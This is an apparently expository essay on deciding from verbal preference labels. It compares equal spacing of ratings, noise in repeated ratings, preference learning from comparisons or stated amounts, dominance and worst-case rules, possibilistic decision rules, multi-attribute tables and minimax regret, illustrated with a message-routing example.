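The economists Bond and Lang raised a similar objection to research on happiness. People who give the same answer on a survey may still differ, and if those differences are related to what a researcher is studying, they could reverse a result even when the answers are evenly spaced. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested this by measuring life satisfaction on both a discrete and a continuous scale, found almost identical results, and concluded that the problem is minor. That is reassuring for surveys with many respondents and eleven possible answers. But with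 three labels, each label covers a much larger part of the scale, and a system choosing a route for one message can't average out the differences across many respondents.

### Labels that depend on the other outcomes

Suppose a system asks a user on Monday to rate deliveries that take ten minutes, two hours and five hours, and she calls them good, fair and bad. On Tuesday it asks about two hours, one day and one week, and she again answers good, fair and bad. Her rating of a two-hour delivery has risen from fair to good, but her opinion of it hasn't changed. Both times, she reasonably used the words to distinguish the outcomes in front of her.

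If the system stores all six labels, it has two incompatible labels for two hours. If Tuesday's question had started with three hours instead, the conflict would be harder to notice. The system would store "fair" for both a two-hour delay and a one-day delay, and would treat them as equally good.

This happens because the system sets "bad" to 0 and "good" to 1 in both sessions, although the range runs from five hours to ten minutes on Monday and from a week to a few hours on Tuesday. If the system knew the utilities of two outcomes on both scales, it could convert one scale into the other. A simpler solution is to show the user the same best and worst outcomes every time, so that "bad" and "good" always refer to the same things. But if the range is so wide that the worst outcome is always a lost message, the user may call every delay under a day "good", and the system will no longer be able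 to tell those delays apart.

### Ratings that change on repetition

People also change their ratings when nothing else has changed. *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* (2017) describes an experiment in which people rated film trailers several times. Only 35% of the participants were consistent throughout. About half used two different ratings for the same trailer, and 15% used three or more.

The experiment was about recommender systems, programs that predict which films or products someone will like. Designers compare these programs by measuring how close their predictions come to users' ratings. But users may rate the same things differently on another day, and *Human Uncertainty and Ranking Error* argues that one program can beat another the first time and lose when the users rate again.

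In the message example, a user whose $f$ is 0.5 might call the late delivery "fair" seven times out of ten, "good" twice and "bad" once. When she says "good", the system gives late and prompt delivery the same utility and chooses A, so she loses 0.1. Averaged over all her answers, the loss is only 0.02, because the system chooses the right route when she says "fair" or "bad".

Asking her repeatedly and averaging the results would remove most of the random variation. But with equal spacing the average would settle at

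$$0.1 \times 0 + 0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.55,$$

and if the system gave "fair" the number 0.7, it would settle at 0.69. More ratings give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity if the numbers for the labels are wrong.

### How much information a rating carries

Kluver, Nguyen and colleagues (2012), in *How Many Bits Per Rating*, wanted to know how much a rating reveals about what the user prefers, once one allows for noise like this. They measured it in *bits*. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The information that one quantity $X$ provides about another quantity $Y$ is their *mutual information*,

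$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} P(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)},$$

which is 0 if $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated.

Nobody can observe a preference directly, so Kluver and colleagues compared two ratings that the same user gave to the same film at different times. If only the user's preference connects the two ratings, the first contains at least as much information about the preference as it does about the second rating. The mutual information of the two ratings is therefore a lower limit on how much information one rating contains about the preference. For example, if someone uses thumbs up and thumbs down equally often and gives the same answer 80% of the time on a second viewing, each rating contains at least 0.28 bits of information about their preference.

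The estimate depends on two assumptions that Kluver and colleagues themselves call big. The first is that users' preferences did not change between the two ratings. The second is that users did not copy their earlier answer from memory, because copying would make the ratings agree more than the preference alone could explain.

Using ratings that other researchers had collected, they got these figures:

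| Answers on the scale | Bits per rating | Bits if every answer were equally common and free of noise |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.423 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.825 | 2.58 |
| 10 | 0.813 | 3.32 |

The six-point scale carried almost twice as much information as the two-point scale, but the ten-point scale carried no more than the six-point one. Kluver and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation, where extra answers added information up to a limit, which was lower when the ratings were noisier. So a designer can reduce the loss from pooling by replacing three labels with six, but probably can't reduce it much further by using twenty.

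Longer scales take more time, but the extra information seems to outweigh the delay. Kluver and colleagues combined their figures with another study's measurements of speed and estimated 0.108 bits per second for the two-point scale and 0.188 for the ten-point scale. These rates imply that a rating takes about 3.9 seconds on the two-point scale and 4.3 seconds on the ten-point scale, which yields almost twice the information. The comparison is rough because it combines studies that different researchers ran for other purposes. At the time, nobody had randomly assigned users to different scales and asked them to rate everything twice.

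Counting bits treats all distinctions between preferences alike, whether or not a decision depends on them. A bound query at 0.6 provides at most one bit, but that bit settles the choice between the two routes for a message. A rating on a ten-point scale provides nearly as much information on average, but most of it may be irrelevant to that choice.

### Satisfaction and risk

A user's satisfaction with an outcome can differ from its utility. Two users may both feel that a late message is exactly halfway between a prompt one and none at all, but if the second dislikes risk, the first user's utility for it could be 0.5 and the second's 0.7. The first user's message should then go by the fast but riskier route and the second's by the slow one, but converting their answers to equally spaced utilities sends both by the fast route.

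Both users space their labels in the same way, so a better study of how people space labels wouldn't correct this mistake. Kaiser and Lepinteur asked participants about distances between levels of satisfaction, and even a $C$ of exactly 0 wouldn't show which gambles they would accept. Re-rating experiments wouldn't show this either, because participants rate films or trailers and don't consider gambles.

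Words for probabilities cause a similar problem. If someone tells the system that the fast route is "likely" to work, and the system takes this to mean 0.6 when the speaker meant 0.8, it will underestimate the expected utility of B by 0.2. Unlike with utilities, however, the system can often count how many messages get through and stop relying on the word.

### The case for equal spacing

One defence is that small errors in the utilities will seldom change the decision, as Chu and Halpern expect. They add that when such errors do change it, the competing actions have roughly equal expected utilities, so a wrong choice does little harm. In the message example, a user whose $f$ is 0.61 loses only 0.01 if the system chooses the fast route.

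This works for small errors, but the word "fair" doesn't guarantee a small error. A user's $f$ could be 0.9, far outside the region of doubt, with nothing to indicate this to the system. Chu and Halpern themselves advise great care when results depend sensitively on the details of the utilities.

Survey research offers more direct evidence, because economists have for decades averaged answers to questions about life satisfaction as if the answers were evenly spaced. Kaiser and Lepinteur collected 73 papers from leading economics journals and reproduced 28,522 estimates of how satisfaction changes with things like income, age and unemployment. They then calculated whether a different spacing could reverse the sign of each estimate, so that something that seemed to raise satisfaction would seem to lower it.

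About 60% of the estimates could be reversed if any spacing that kept the answers in order were allowed. If only spacings about as uneven as the average in the slider experiment were allowed, about 25% could be reversed. Even 25% is a worst case, because it includes every estimate that some spacing of that unevenness would reverse, and most people may space the answers differently. Among the estimates on which the papers based their conclusions, hardly any that were statistically significant at the 5% level changed sign under plausible spacings. The pattern was similar for another 23,104 estimates from studies of trust, attitudes to risk and political opinions.

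People's behaviour also suggests that the steps on a satisfaction scale are roughly equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite an earlier study by Kaiser and Oswald, which found a nearly linear relationship between people's satisfaction with their job, home or health and their likelihood of later quitting or moving. If the gap between 2 and 3 were much larger than the gap between 7 and 8, one would expect it to make a much larger difference to what people do.

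Equal spacing did worse when Kaiser and Lepinteur looked at the relative size of effects. The signs for income and unemployment were fairly robust, but the amount of income that would make up for unemployment varied a great deal, even under plausible spacings. For example, suppose a lower price moves a user's label for a flight from bad to fair, and a shorter flight time moves it from fair to good. With equal spacing, the two improvements are worth the same. If $f$ is 0.6, the lower price is worth 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much as the shorter flight. If $f$ is 0.4, it is worth only two thirds as much. Both spacings have a $C$ of just 0.2. Ratings are therefore much less reliable for working out how many dollars a user would pay to save an hour than for telling whether she likes shorter flights.

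The results about signs also come from comparisons that tend to favour equal spacing. If losing a job makes people less likely to be above each level of the scale, the brackets in the formula all have the same sign, and no spacing can make unemployment look good. Kaiser and Lepinteur's calculations show that reversal becomes easier as the effect varies more across the scale. The two message routes are an extreme case, since A is better at avoiding "bad" and B is better at reaching "good". Equal spacing is least reliable in a choice between a safe, middling action and a risky one, which is the kind of choice that requires cardinal information.

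### Comparisons without strengths

Developers of language models collect preferences in a form that holds even less information than labels. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and adjust the model to give more answers like the preferred one. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no procedure using only such comparisons can always find the model the developer would like best.

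The proof uses two models that differ on only two prompts. The first model gives the better answer to a medical question, say, and the second gives the better answer to a request for a poem. Two developers agree on which answer is better in each case, but one cares more about the medical question and prefers the first model, while the other cares more about the poem and prefers the second. Their comparisons are identical, so any procedure that relies on them must choose the same model for both developers, which will be the wrong choice for one of them. More comparisons wouldn't help, because the developers would agree on those too.

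The argument about "fair" also applies to choosing a model, which means weighing improvements on some prompts against losses on others. Comparisons show which option is better but not by how much. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common method that uses only comparisons, it performed worse than before training on 27% of the test prompts.

DPO does assign sizes to the differences, but it infers them from how often people would choose one answer over the other. It relies on the *Bradley-Terry model*, in which the probability of preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is

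$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}},$$

where $r$ is the score of an answer. Almost everyone would prefer an answer without a spelling mistake to the same answer with one. Almost everyone would also prefer correct medical advice to dangerous advice. The model therefore gives both improvements about the same size. In practice, the data usually contain only one comparison of each pair of answers, so there isn't even a frequency to go by. Whitfill and Slocum don't think a rating scale solves the problem either, because 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as 1 out of 5 in any useful sense.

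They asked for amounts of money instead. Five people compared more than 25,000 pairs of answers and said how much they would pay, out of a fixed imaginary budget, to have the better answer instead of the worse one. In one pair that received a high amount, the question was about common data structures and the worse answer was only an error message. In one that received a low amount, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and one was a little more formal. The participants reported that giving an amount took about 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer.

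Whitfill and Slocum then trained models so that the difference between the scores of two answers would match the stated amount $w$, by minimizing

$$\sum_i \big(r(x_i, y_i') - r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the prompt and $y_i'$ the better answer. To test whether this led to better choices, they first used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that people could compare the whole models. In 401 trials, the method with amounts chose the model people preferred 90% of the time, and DPO did so 83% of the time. The two methods disagreed in 48 trials, in which the method with amounts was right 92% of the time and DPO 33%.

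According to the theorem, comparisons alone can't guarantee the best choice, but DPO's 83% shows that they often lead to it. Equal spacing often does too.

In a more realistic test, Whitfill and Slocum trained an open language model, Mistral-7B, on the real data. Trained with amounts, it produced the preferred answer 51.6% of the time, hardly more than the 51.1% with DPO. When they weighted each pair by how much people would pay, the gap widened to 56.7% against 52.8%. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the model trained with amounts did worse, with 55.6% against 66.7%. As intended, it had become better at the comparisons people cared about and worse at the others. On Arena-Hard, a test that counts how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4, the model trained with amounts won 5.9% of the time and the DPO model 3.8%, a large relative improvement, though both lost nearly every comparison.

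Money also has problems as a measure of utility. The proof that the method finds the best model assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much they have already spent. The payments were also hypothetical. The theorem is about one developer's preferences, but the amounts came from five people. Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's amounts by their standard deviation to make them comparable, which assumes that all five care equally about the quality of answers. If one person cares much more than the rest, the calculation removes that difference.

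A system that sends messages could ask its user a similar question. Suppose she would pay $7 to have a message arrive late instead of never, and another $3 to have it arrive promptly. The gap from bad to fair is then 7/10 of the whole scale, so $f$ is 0.7 and the system would choose the slow route. But she has only said what she would pay for guaranteed improvements, so the system would still be assuming that she would give up a late message for a 0.7 chance of prompt delivery.

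## Choosing an action from the labels alone

A system can avoid the problems of conversion by never converting. It then keeps the user's labels as an ordered list and works only with the probability of each label. Suppose it still has the slow route A and the fast route B for a message, and gains a third action, C, in which it tries the fast route and resends the message by the slow route if the first copy doesn't arrive. If the second message costs nothing, the probabilities are:

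| Action | Good | Fair | Bad | At least fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (slow route) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B (fast route) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| C (fast, then slow) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1 |

### Dominance

The system can choose C without knowing the utility $f$ of a late ("fair") delivery. C is as likely as B to give a good outcome and more likely to give at least a fair one. Compared with A, C is as likely to give at least a fair outcome and more likely to give a good one. Decision theorists call this *first-order stochastic dominance*. One action dominates another if, for every label, it is at least as likely to give that label or a better one, and for some label it is more likely to do so.

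One action dominates another exactly when it is better under every increasing numbering of the labels. This follows from the earlier formula, which weights each gap between neighbouring labels by the difference between the two actions' chances of an outcome above that gap. For A and B those differences are 0.4 and −0.6, so neither dominates.

Dominance assumes little about users except that they prefer better labels. Even people who violate the independence condition in Allais's hundred-ticket lottery can accept it. But it often doesn't settle the choice. If we draw the probabilities for two actions at random, with every combination equally likely, one action dominates the other with probability $2/K$, where $K$ is the number of labels. This is two thirds with three labels, two fifths with five and one fifth with ten. Dominance may settle an even smaller share of real choices, because designers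 usually remove dominated actions when they notice them.

One option can also dominate another by label without dominating it by outcome. For the earlier user who called both a two-hour and a five-hour delay fair, the route that always takes five hours dominates by label the two-hour route that loses one message in twenty, although the two-hour route is much better for her. The system can prevent this by asking which of two "fair" outcomes is better and then checking for dominance in the ranking of outcomes, where neither route dominates.

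### Worst case, best case and median

The system needs a further rule to decide between A and B. Under the *worst-case rule*, or maximin, which goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, it compares the worst outcome of each action. A's worst outcome is fair and B's is bad, so it chooses A. Under the *best-case rule*, it compares the best outcomes and chooses B. Under the *median rule*, it orders each action's outcomes from worst to best and compares the labels at the point where the cumulative probability reaches one half. The probability that B's outcome is good is more than one half, so it chooses B again.

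Each rule imposes an attitude on the user. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, describe the worst-case rule as treating Nature as an adversary who always brings about the worst result of any action. A system using this rule would choose A even if B lost only one message in a million. The best-case rule requires the user to believe that Nature is on her side, and the system would choose B even if B delivered only one message in a million. The median rule requires her not to care what happens in the unlucky cases as long as they make up less than half of the total. The system would choose B if B delivered promptly 51% of the time, but A if that fell to 49%, however bad a failure is.

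Each of the three rules compares the actions at a single point in the line-up of outcomes, either the bottom, the top or the middle. A designer could pick any other point, such as one tenth of the way up. The first 40% of B's line-up is bad and the rest is good, so any point below 40% leads to A and any point above it leads to B. By picking the point, the designer decides how large a chance of a bad outcome the user would accept, which is close to the question she would have answered in a bound query.

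The rules can also fail to show C's advantage, because C ties with A under the worst-case rule and with B under the other two. The system should therefore remove dominated actions first, then apply one of these rules to the rest.

Lehmann's *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* treats a version of the worst-case rule as expected utility with extreme numbers. In the message example, bad has utility $-1$, fair $-\epsilon$ and good $-\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is an infinitesimal, a positive number smaller than every ordinary positive number. The expected utilities are

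$$EU(A) = -\epsilon, \qquad EU(B) = -0.4 - 0.6\,\epsilon^2, \qquad EU(C) = -0.4\,\epsilon - 0.6\,\epsilon^2,$$

so C comes first, A second and B last. Rescaling bad to 0 and good to 1 gives $f = 1/(1+\epsilon)$, which is only infinitesimally below 1. The rule thus suits someone for whom a delay is almost nothing compared with losing the message. If her $f$ is really 0.3, choosing A costs her 0.3.

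### Likelihoods in words

Users may find probabilities as hard to supply as utilities. In the 1990s, artificial intelligence researchers began to develop *qualitative decision theory*, for making decisions from the partial and general statements people make, such as "I'd like to retire early" or "that's unlikely". *Decision-making with Sugeno integrals*, by Couceiro, Dubois and colleagues, names recommender systems and the configuration of web pages as typical applications. In both, people must answer quickly online, and precise preferences are difficult to obtain but not crucial.

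Medicine provided some early evidence that precision matters less than one might expect. *Qualitative frameworks for decision support* (Fox and Krause, 1992) reports a comparison of two programs for diagnosing five stomach and bowel conditions. One calculated probabilities from a table of symptoms and diseases. The other used rules without numbers, for example that an elderly patient who has lost weight may have cancer. Both were right about 70% of the time. In a study of gynaecology, the two approaches gave different results only for patients with rare conditions. But these studies tested the precision of probabilities, not utilities. Counting correct diagnoses treats a missed cancer the same as a missed ulcer, and a rare condition may be the most harmful one to miss.

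The best-developed qualitative rules use *possibility theory*, in which each state of the world has a level of plausibility on an ordered scale. At least one state must be fully plausible, and several can be. An event is as plausible as its most plausible state, so plausibilities don't add up as probabilities do. Dubois and Prade (1995), in *Possibility Theory as a Basis for Qualitative Decision Theory*, proposed a way to combine these levels with ordered values for outcomes. If both scales run from 0 to $n$, $\pi(s)$ is the plausibility of state $s$, and $u(a,s)$ is the value of what action $a$ leads to in that state, the *pessimistic* value of the action is

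$$V^{-}(a) = \min_{s}\,\max\{\,n-\pi(s),\; u(a,s)\,\}$$

and the *optimistic* value is

$$V^{+}(a) = \max_{s}\,\min\{\,\pi(s),\; u(a,s)\,\}.$$

The numbers only mark positions on the scale, and $n-\pi(s)$ reverses the scale. In the pessimistic rule, a bad result in state $s$ can't lower the value of an action below $n-\pi(s)$, so it matters less when $s is less plausible. In the optimistic rule, a good result in $s$ can't raise the value above $\pi(s)$.

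Suppose the scale has five levels from 0 to 4. It is fully plausible (4) that the fast link works and quite plausible (3) that it fails. The label "bad" is 0, "fair" is 2 and "good" is 4.

| Action | Link works (4) | Link fails (3) | Pessimistic value | Optimistic value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fair (2) | Fair (2) | 2 | 2 |
| B | Good (4) | Bad (0) | 1 | 4 |
| C | Good (4) | Fair (2) | 2 | 4 |

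B's pessimistic value, for example, is the smaller of max(0, 4) = 4 and max(1, 0) = 1. A pessimistic system chooses A, and an optimistic one chooses B. If a failure were barely plausible (1), B's pessimistic value would rise to 3 and even a pessimistic system would choose B. When every state is fully plausible, the pessimistic rule becomes the worst-case rule, as Dubois and Prade point out, and the optimistic rule becomes the best-case rule.

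These attitudes are still extreme. Couceiro and colleagues explain that the optimistic rule requires full trust in an event or in its opposite, and the pessimistic rule requires full distrust in one of them. Suppose a fair coin toss, with heads and tails both fully plausible, gives a good result on heads and a bad one on tails. An optimist values this toss as much as a certain good result and a pessimist values it no more than a certain bad one, but few users would agree with either.

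Dubois, Prade and Sabbadin (2013) say the rules are meant for decisions that someone makes once. But a program that sends thousands of messages makes the same decision repeatedly. If it always uses B, it will lose about 400 of every thousand messages, and how often messages are lost matters more to the user than whether any one loss was plausible.

### One scale for likelihood and value

To apply either possibilistic rule, a system has to compare likelihoods with values. In the message example, A's pessimistic value is the level of "fair", and B's is 4 minus the plausibility of a failure. The system compared 2 with 1 and preferred A. Suppose the designer had put a failure at 2 and "fair" at 1. Success would still be more plausible than failure, and "fair" would still lie between "bad" and "good", but the system would compare 1 with 2 and prefer B. So the two rankings don't determine the choice.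 Instead of supplying the missing number $f$, the designer has to decide how "fair" compares with "quite plausible".

Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, give an example in which adding the same amount to every outcome's value changes the choice. One state has plausibility 1 and another 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first action gives the best of four outcomes in the more plausible state and the worst in the other. The second action gives the second-best outcome in the more plausible state and the third-best in the other. If the outcomes have values 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the pessimistic values of the actions are 0.4 and 0.3, and the first is better. If 0.5 is added to each outcome, giving 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the pessimistic values are 0.6 and 0.7, and the second is better. The same addition would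 not change a choice based on expected utility. In this respect, the possibilistic rules need more information than expected utility does.

Giang and Shenoy's theory suggests how a system could ask for the missing link. It describes an outcome by a gamble that the user considers equally good, and records how plausible the gamble's best and worst outcomes are. This is a standard gamble in words, so the system might ask whether a late message is better than one that will probably arrive promptly but could "quite plausibly" get lost. According to *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty* (2012), the theory includes both the pessimistic and optimistic rules, so the designer doesn't have to decide in advance whether the user is a pessimist or an optimist. But the question is still about risk, and two users can mean different things by "quite plausibly".

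A system can also choose without the common scale. Fargier and Perny study rules that compare two actions state by state and prefer the one that does at least as well in the more likely set of states. They prove that, under a few mild conditions, no other kind of rule is possible if a choice may depend only on which action does better in each state. When likelihood is measured by probability, such a rule favours B over A, because B is better when the link works, and the link is more likely to work than to fail. The size of the stakes doesn't affect the choice, so the system would still choose B if a failure exposed a patient's medical records instead of losing a message.

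Comparing actions in this way can also go round in a circle. Suppose three states are equally likely and three actions have these results:

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | Good | Fair | Bad |
| G | Fair | Bad | Good |
| H | Bad | Good | Fair |

F is better than G in two of the three states, G is better than H in two, and H is better than F in two. A system that kept switching to the better action would never stop, although all three actions have the same chance of each label. Fargier and Perny note that strict preferences never form such a cycle if the rule uses possibility instead of probability. One version of the rule prefers whichever action does better in the most plausible state where the two differ. It ranks none of F, G and H above another, but it also ignores the stakes.

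Zapico (2003), in *On Axiomatic Foundations for Qualitative Decision Theory*, extends the possibilistic rules to scales on which some levels can't be compared, which would suit a user with incomplete preferences. Most of her rules still require the two scales to be commensurate, though she makes a first attempt to weaken that requirement.

### Ties between unequal actions

A second weakness of the possibilistic rules is that each uses only the decisive result and ignores the others. In the table of the three routes, A and C have the same pessimistic value, although C is never worse than A and is better whenever the link works. B and C have the same optimistic value, although C is better when the link fails.

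One remedy is to apply the pessimistic rule first and use the optimistic rule to break ties. That ranks C above A, because both have a pessimistic value of 2, but C's optimistic value is 4 and A's is 2. It doesn't remove every tie. If three states are fully plausible, an action that gives bad, fair and good outcomes still ties with one that gives bad, bad and good, because their worst and best outcomes are the same.

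In 2003, Fargier and Sabbadin proposed a finer comparison than the minimum alone. Their rule, *leximin*, sorts each action's values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest values, then the second lowest, until it finds a difference. *Leximax*, the corresponding change to the optimistic rule, starts from the highest value. Under the pessimistic rule, route A has the sorted values 2 and 2, and C has 2 and 4, so C ranks higher. In the example with three states, the second-lowest results are fair and bad, so the first action ranks higher.

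However, the refined comparison depends on how the designer divides the states. Suppose rain and dry weather are both fully plausible. One action gives a bad result in rain and a good one in dry weather, and another gives a fair result in rain and a bad one in dry weather. Sorted from worst to best, their results are (bad, good) and (bad, fair), so the first action is better. If the designer now lists morning rain and afternoon rain as separate states, the sorted results become (bad, bad, good) and (bad, fair, fair), and the second action is better. Probabilities would prevent this, because the two kinds of rain would share the probability of rain. A possibilistic system can treat both as fully plausible and count the same result twice.

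### Generalized expected utility

Each rule so far combines likelihoods with values and then combines the results into one overall value for an action. Chu and Halpern called this pattern *generalized expected utility* in *Great Expectations. Part I* (2003). They had in mind designers of software agents whose users might describe outcomes as "terrific" or "terrible".

In the general version, likelihoods and utilities can be words, numbers or anything else. The designer supplies an operation $\otimes$ in place of multiplying probabilities by utilities, an operation $\oplus$ in place of adding up the products, and a relation that says which totals are better. The value of an action is then

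$$GEU(a) = \bigoplus_{x} Pl_a(x) \otimes x,$$

where $x$ runs over the utilities the action can lead to, and $Pl_a(x)$ is the plausibility that it leads to $x$. There are few restrictions. The order and grouping of the terms must not affect $\oplus$, combining a utility with certainty must leave it unchanged, and the totals must respect the ranking of the utilities.

If $\otimes$ takes the smaller of two levels and $\oplus$ the larger, the formula gives the optimistic possibilistic rule. If $\oplus$ takes the smallest utility and $\otimes$ ignores every likelihood except impossibility, it gives the worst-case rule. A system could apply the worst-case rule directly to labels, and would then rate A "fair" and B "bad".

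Chu and Halpern prove that every preference relation on actions has a representation of this kind, even if the preferences are incomplete or circular. In their proof, each outcome is its own utility and each set of states is its own plausibility. The operation $\otimes$ pairs a set of states with an outcome, and $\oplus$ collects the pairs. The value of B is then the list "prompt if the link works, lost if it fails", which is B itself. They rank these lists the same way the user ranks the actions.

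To write down this representation, a designer would already have to know whether the user prefers A or B. The theorem doesn't help the designer find this out, because users who prefer A and users who prefer B both have a representation. The representation also isn't unique, so the designer can't use it to tell how much the user likes something, as they could with ordinary utilities. Chu and Halpern accept that their framework gives no advice about what to choose. They want a way to express and compare decision rules without excluding any preferences at the start.

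The advice comes from the restrictions a designer adds. Savage used a set of conditions to derive expected utility from preferences. Chu and Halpern translate six of them into conditions on the operations and the ranking of totals. A designer can then impose only some of these, for example by requiring transitivity but allowing incomplete preferences.

One of Savage's conditions is that a choice between two actions shouldn't depend on states in which they have the same result. Suppose one action gives a fair result and another gives a good one if the link works, and both give the same result if it fails. Under the worst-case rule, the actions tie if that shared result is bad, but the second is preferred if it is good. The translated condition therefore fails when $\oplus$ takes the minimum, for the same reason that the possibilistic rules produce ties between unequal actions.

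In the second part of their work, Chu and Halpern ask which decision rules fit the formula if the user's utilities and likelihoods must stay exactly as they are. A rule must rank guaranteed results by their utility and treat two actions alike if they give every utility the same plausibility. When there are no likelihoods, it must treat two actions alike if they have the same utility in every state. The worst-case rule and a rule that minimizes the largest possible regret both qualify. If only the order of the utilities and likelihoods has to stay the same, nearly every rule qualifies.

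The framework also can't recover information that the description of the outcomes leaves out. In Chu and Halpern's example, Alice has a red umbrella and a blue one, and the only outcomes are getting wet and staying dry. The two umbrellas have the same value under any choice of operations, even if she prefers the red one. Similarly, if a system uses the labels themselves as utilities, a two-hour delay and a five-hour delay have the same value when the user calls both "fair".

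### Tables of rules for several attributes

A label for a whole outcome often has to come from labels for its attributes. In DEX, a method that Marko Bohanec and Vladislav Rajkovič developed in Slovenia, a table does this without any numbers. DEXi's *Qualitative Multi-Attribute Model* contrasts such tables with numerical formulas like the weighted sum. For flights with three levels of price and three of duration, a user might fill in this table:

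| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | Good | Good | Fair |
| Medium price | Good | Fair | Bad |
| High price | Fair | Bad | Bad |

Each cell is a rule, such as "if the price is low and the flight is long, it is fair". The user can express interactions that an additive model would rule out, and she can read the table to see why a flight got its label. If she always prefers cheaper and shorter flights, some answers imply others. For example, once she has called a medium-priced long flight bad, an expensive long flight must be bad too.

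Adding a third attribute with three levels raises the number of rules in the table from 9 to 27, and ten attributes with five levels each would need almost ten million rules. DEX keeps tables small by arranging the attributes in a tree. Seat and meal might determine a label for comfort, which then combines with price. If every table combines two attributes and every label has five levels, ten attributes need nine tables with 25 rules each, or 225 rules. This works only if the label for comfort contains everything about the seat and the meal that matters later. If a good seat with a poor meal and a poor seat with a good meal both count as fair comfort, later tables must treat them the same.

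A formula could replace the table. Couceiro and colleagues observe that choosing between options with several attributes has the same mathematical form as choosing under uncertainty, with attributes in place of states and their importance in place of plausibility. The pessimistic rule requires an option to do well on every important attribute, while the optimistic rule requires this of only one. Neither allows ordinary compensation, in which a lower price gradually makes up for a longer flight. Both rules also need a common scale on which the system can compare "cheap" with "short". Couceiro and colleagues let each attribute start with its own scale, but still need a function that maps its levels onto the common one.

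The Russian decision scientist Oleg Larichev and his colleagues designed *verbal decision analysis* to ask only questions that people can answer reliably, and never to turn the answers into numbers. In their method ZAPROS, the user imagines an option with the best level of every attribute and compares ways in which it could get worse. For example, would she rather have an otherwise ideal flight with a medium price or one with a medium duration? Her answers produce a single ranking of all such drops in quality.

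Suppose she ranks them, from least to most serious, as medium duration, medium price, high price and long duration. One flight has a high price and a medium duration, and another has a medium price and a long duration, so neither is better on both attributes. The first flight's smaller drop (medium duration) is less serious than the second's (medium price), and its larger drop (high price) is less serious than the second's (long duration). The system can therefore choose the first flight. If utility is additive, this choice is correct for any numbers that agree with her ranking.

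The number of questions grows much more slowly than in a full table. Ten attributes with five levels each have 40 drops, four for each attribute. The order within each attribute is already known, so the system only has to merge ten ordered lists, which takes at most 135 comparisons if it merges them two at a time.

But a ranking of drops doesn't show how many small drops equal a large one. A flight with a medium price and a medium duration has two minor drops, while a cheap, long flight has only one, which is the most serious of all. The cheap flight is better if the user dislikes long flights only slightly more than medium prices, but the medium flight is better if she dislikes them far more. ZAPROS leaves the two flights unranked, just as dominance leaves A and B unranked.

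## Choosing an action when utilities are known only within limits

A range gives the system more information than a label but less than an exact number. Suppose the user who calls a late message "fair" has answered two bound queries. She prefers the late message to a gamble with a 0.5 chance of prompt delivery, but she prefers the gamble when the chance is 0.8. The utility $f$ of the late message is therefore between 0.5 and 0.8. The system can send the message only once, so it must choose between the slow route A, with expected utility $f$, and the fast route B, with expected utility 0.6. Either route could be better for her, because $f$ could be above or below 0.6.

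The system can treat every answer as a constraint on the user's utility function. If she ranks one outcome above another, the first must have higher utility, and if she prefers one gamble to another, the first must have higher expected utility. Her answers leave a set $U$ of utility functions that fit everything she has said.

### The largest possible loss

Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, propose the choice that limits what the user could lose, whichever function in $U$ is hers. The *maximum regret* of an action $a$ is

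$$MR(a) = \max_{u \in U}\,\max_{a'}\,\big[EU_u(a') - EU_u(a)\big],$$

and the *minimax-regret* choice is the action for which this number is smallest. One can picture an adversary who sees the system's choice and then picks the utility function and the alternative that make the choice look worst.

| Action | Expected utility if $f$ = 0.5 | Expected utility if $f$ = 0.8 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
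| A | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the system chooses A, the most it can lose compared with B is 0.1, when $f$ is 0.5. If it chooses B, the most it can lose compared with A is 0.2, when $f$ is 0.8. The system therefore chooses A. A system that compared the lowest expected utilities, 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B, would choose B and risk losing twice as much.

With only two actions and separate limits on each utility, minimax regret always chooses the same action as setting each utility to the midpoint of its range, which here is 0.65. If the user had given only her labels, $f$ could be anywhere from 0 to 1. She could then lose as much as 0.6 in utility if the system chose A and 0.4 if it chose B. The system would therefore choose B, as it does with equal spacing, but the calculation would also show the possible loss of 0.4.

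The system has to use the same utility function for both actions in a comparison. Suppose another route is as slow as A but loses one message in twenty. Its expected utility, $0.95f$, is between 0.475 and 0.76, which overlaps A's range of 0.5 to 0.8. A is still better for every possible value of $f$, so the system can choose A despite the overlap.

For any pair of actions, finding the largest loss is a linear program, because expected utility is a weighted sum of the unknown utilities. This is easy with a handful of actions, but product configuration has too many options to list. For that problem, Boutilier and colleagues had the program build both the option and the adversary's alternative attribute by attribute. On random problems with 30 attributes, their method needed an average of 47 of about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ possible constraints.

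Each option in these problems has a known outcome, so a complete ranking would be enough to find the best one. The researchers still use numerical utilities because, without them, a system that stops asking early can't calculate how much worse its choice might be than the best option.

### Options that change the choice without being chosen

Savage, who introduced minimax regret, could not give what he called a "categorical" defence of it. One difficulty is that adding an option can change which of the existing options the system chooses, even if it doesn't choose the new one.

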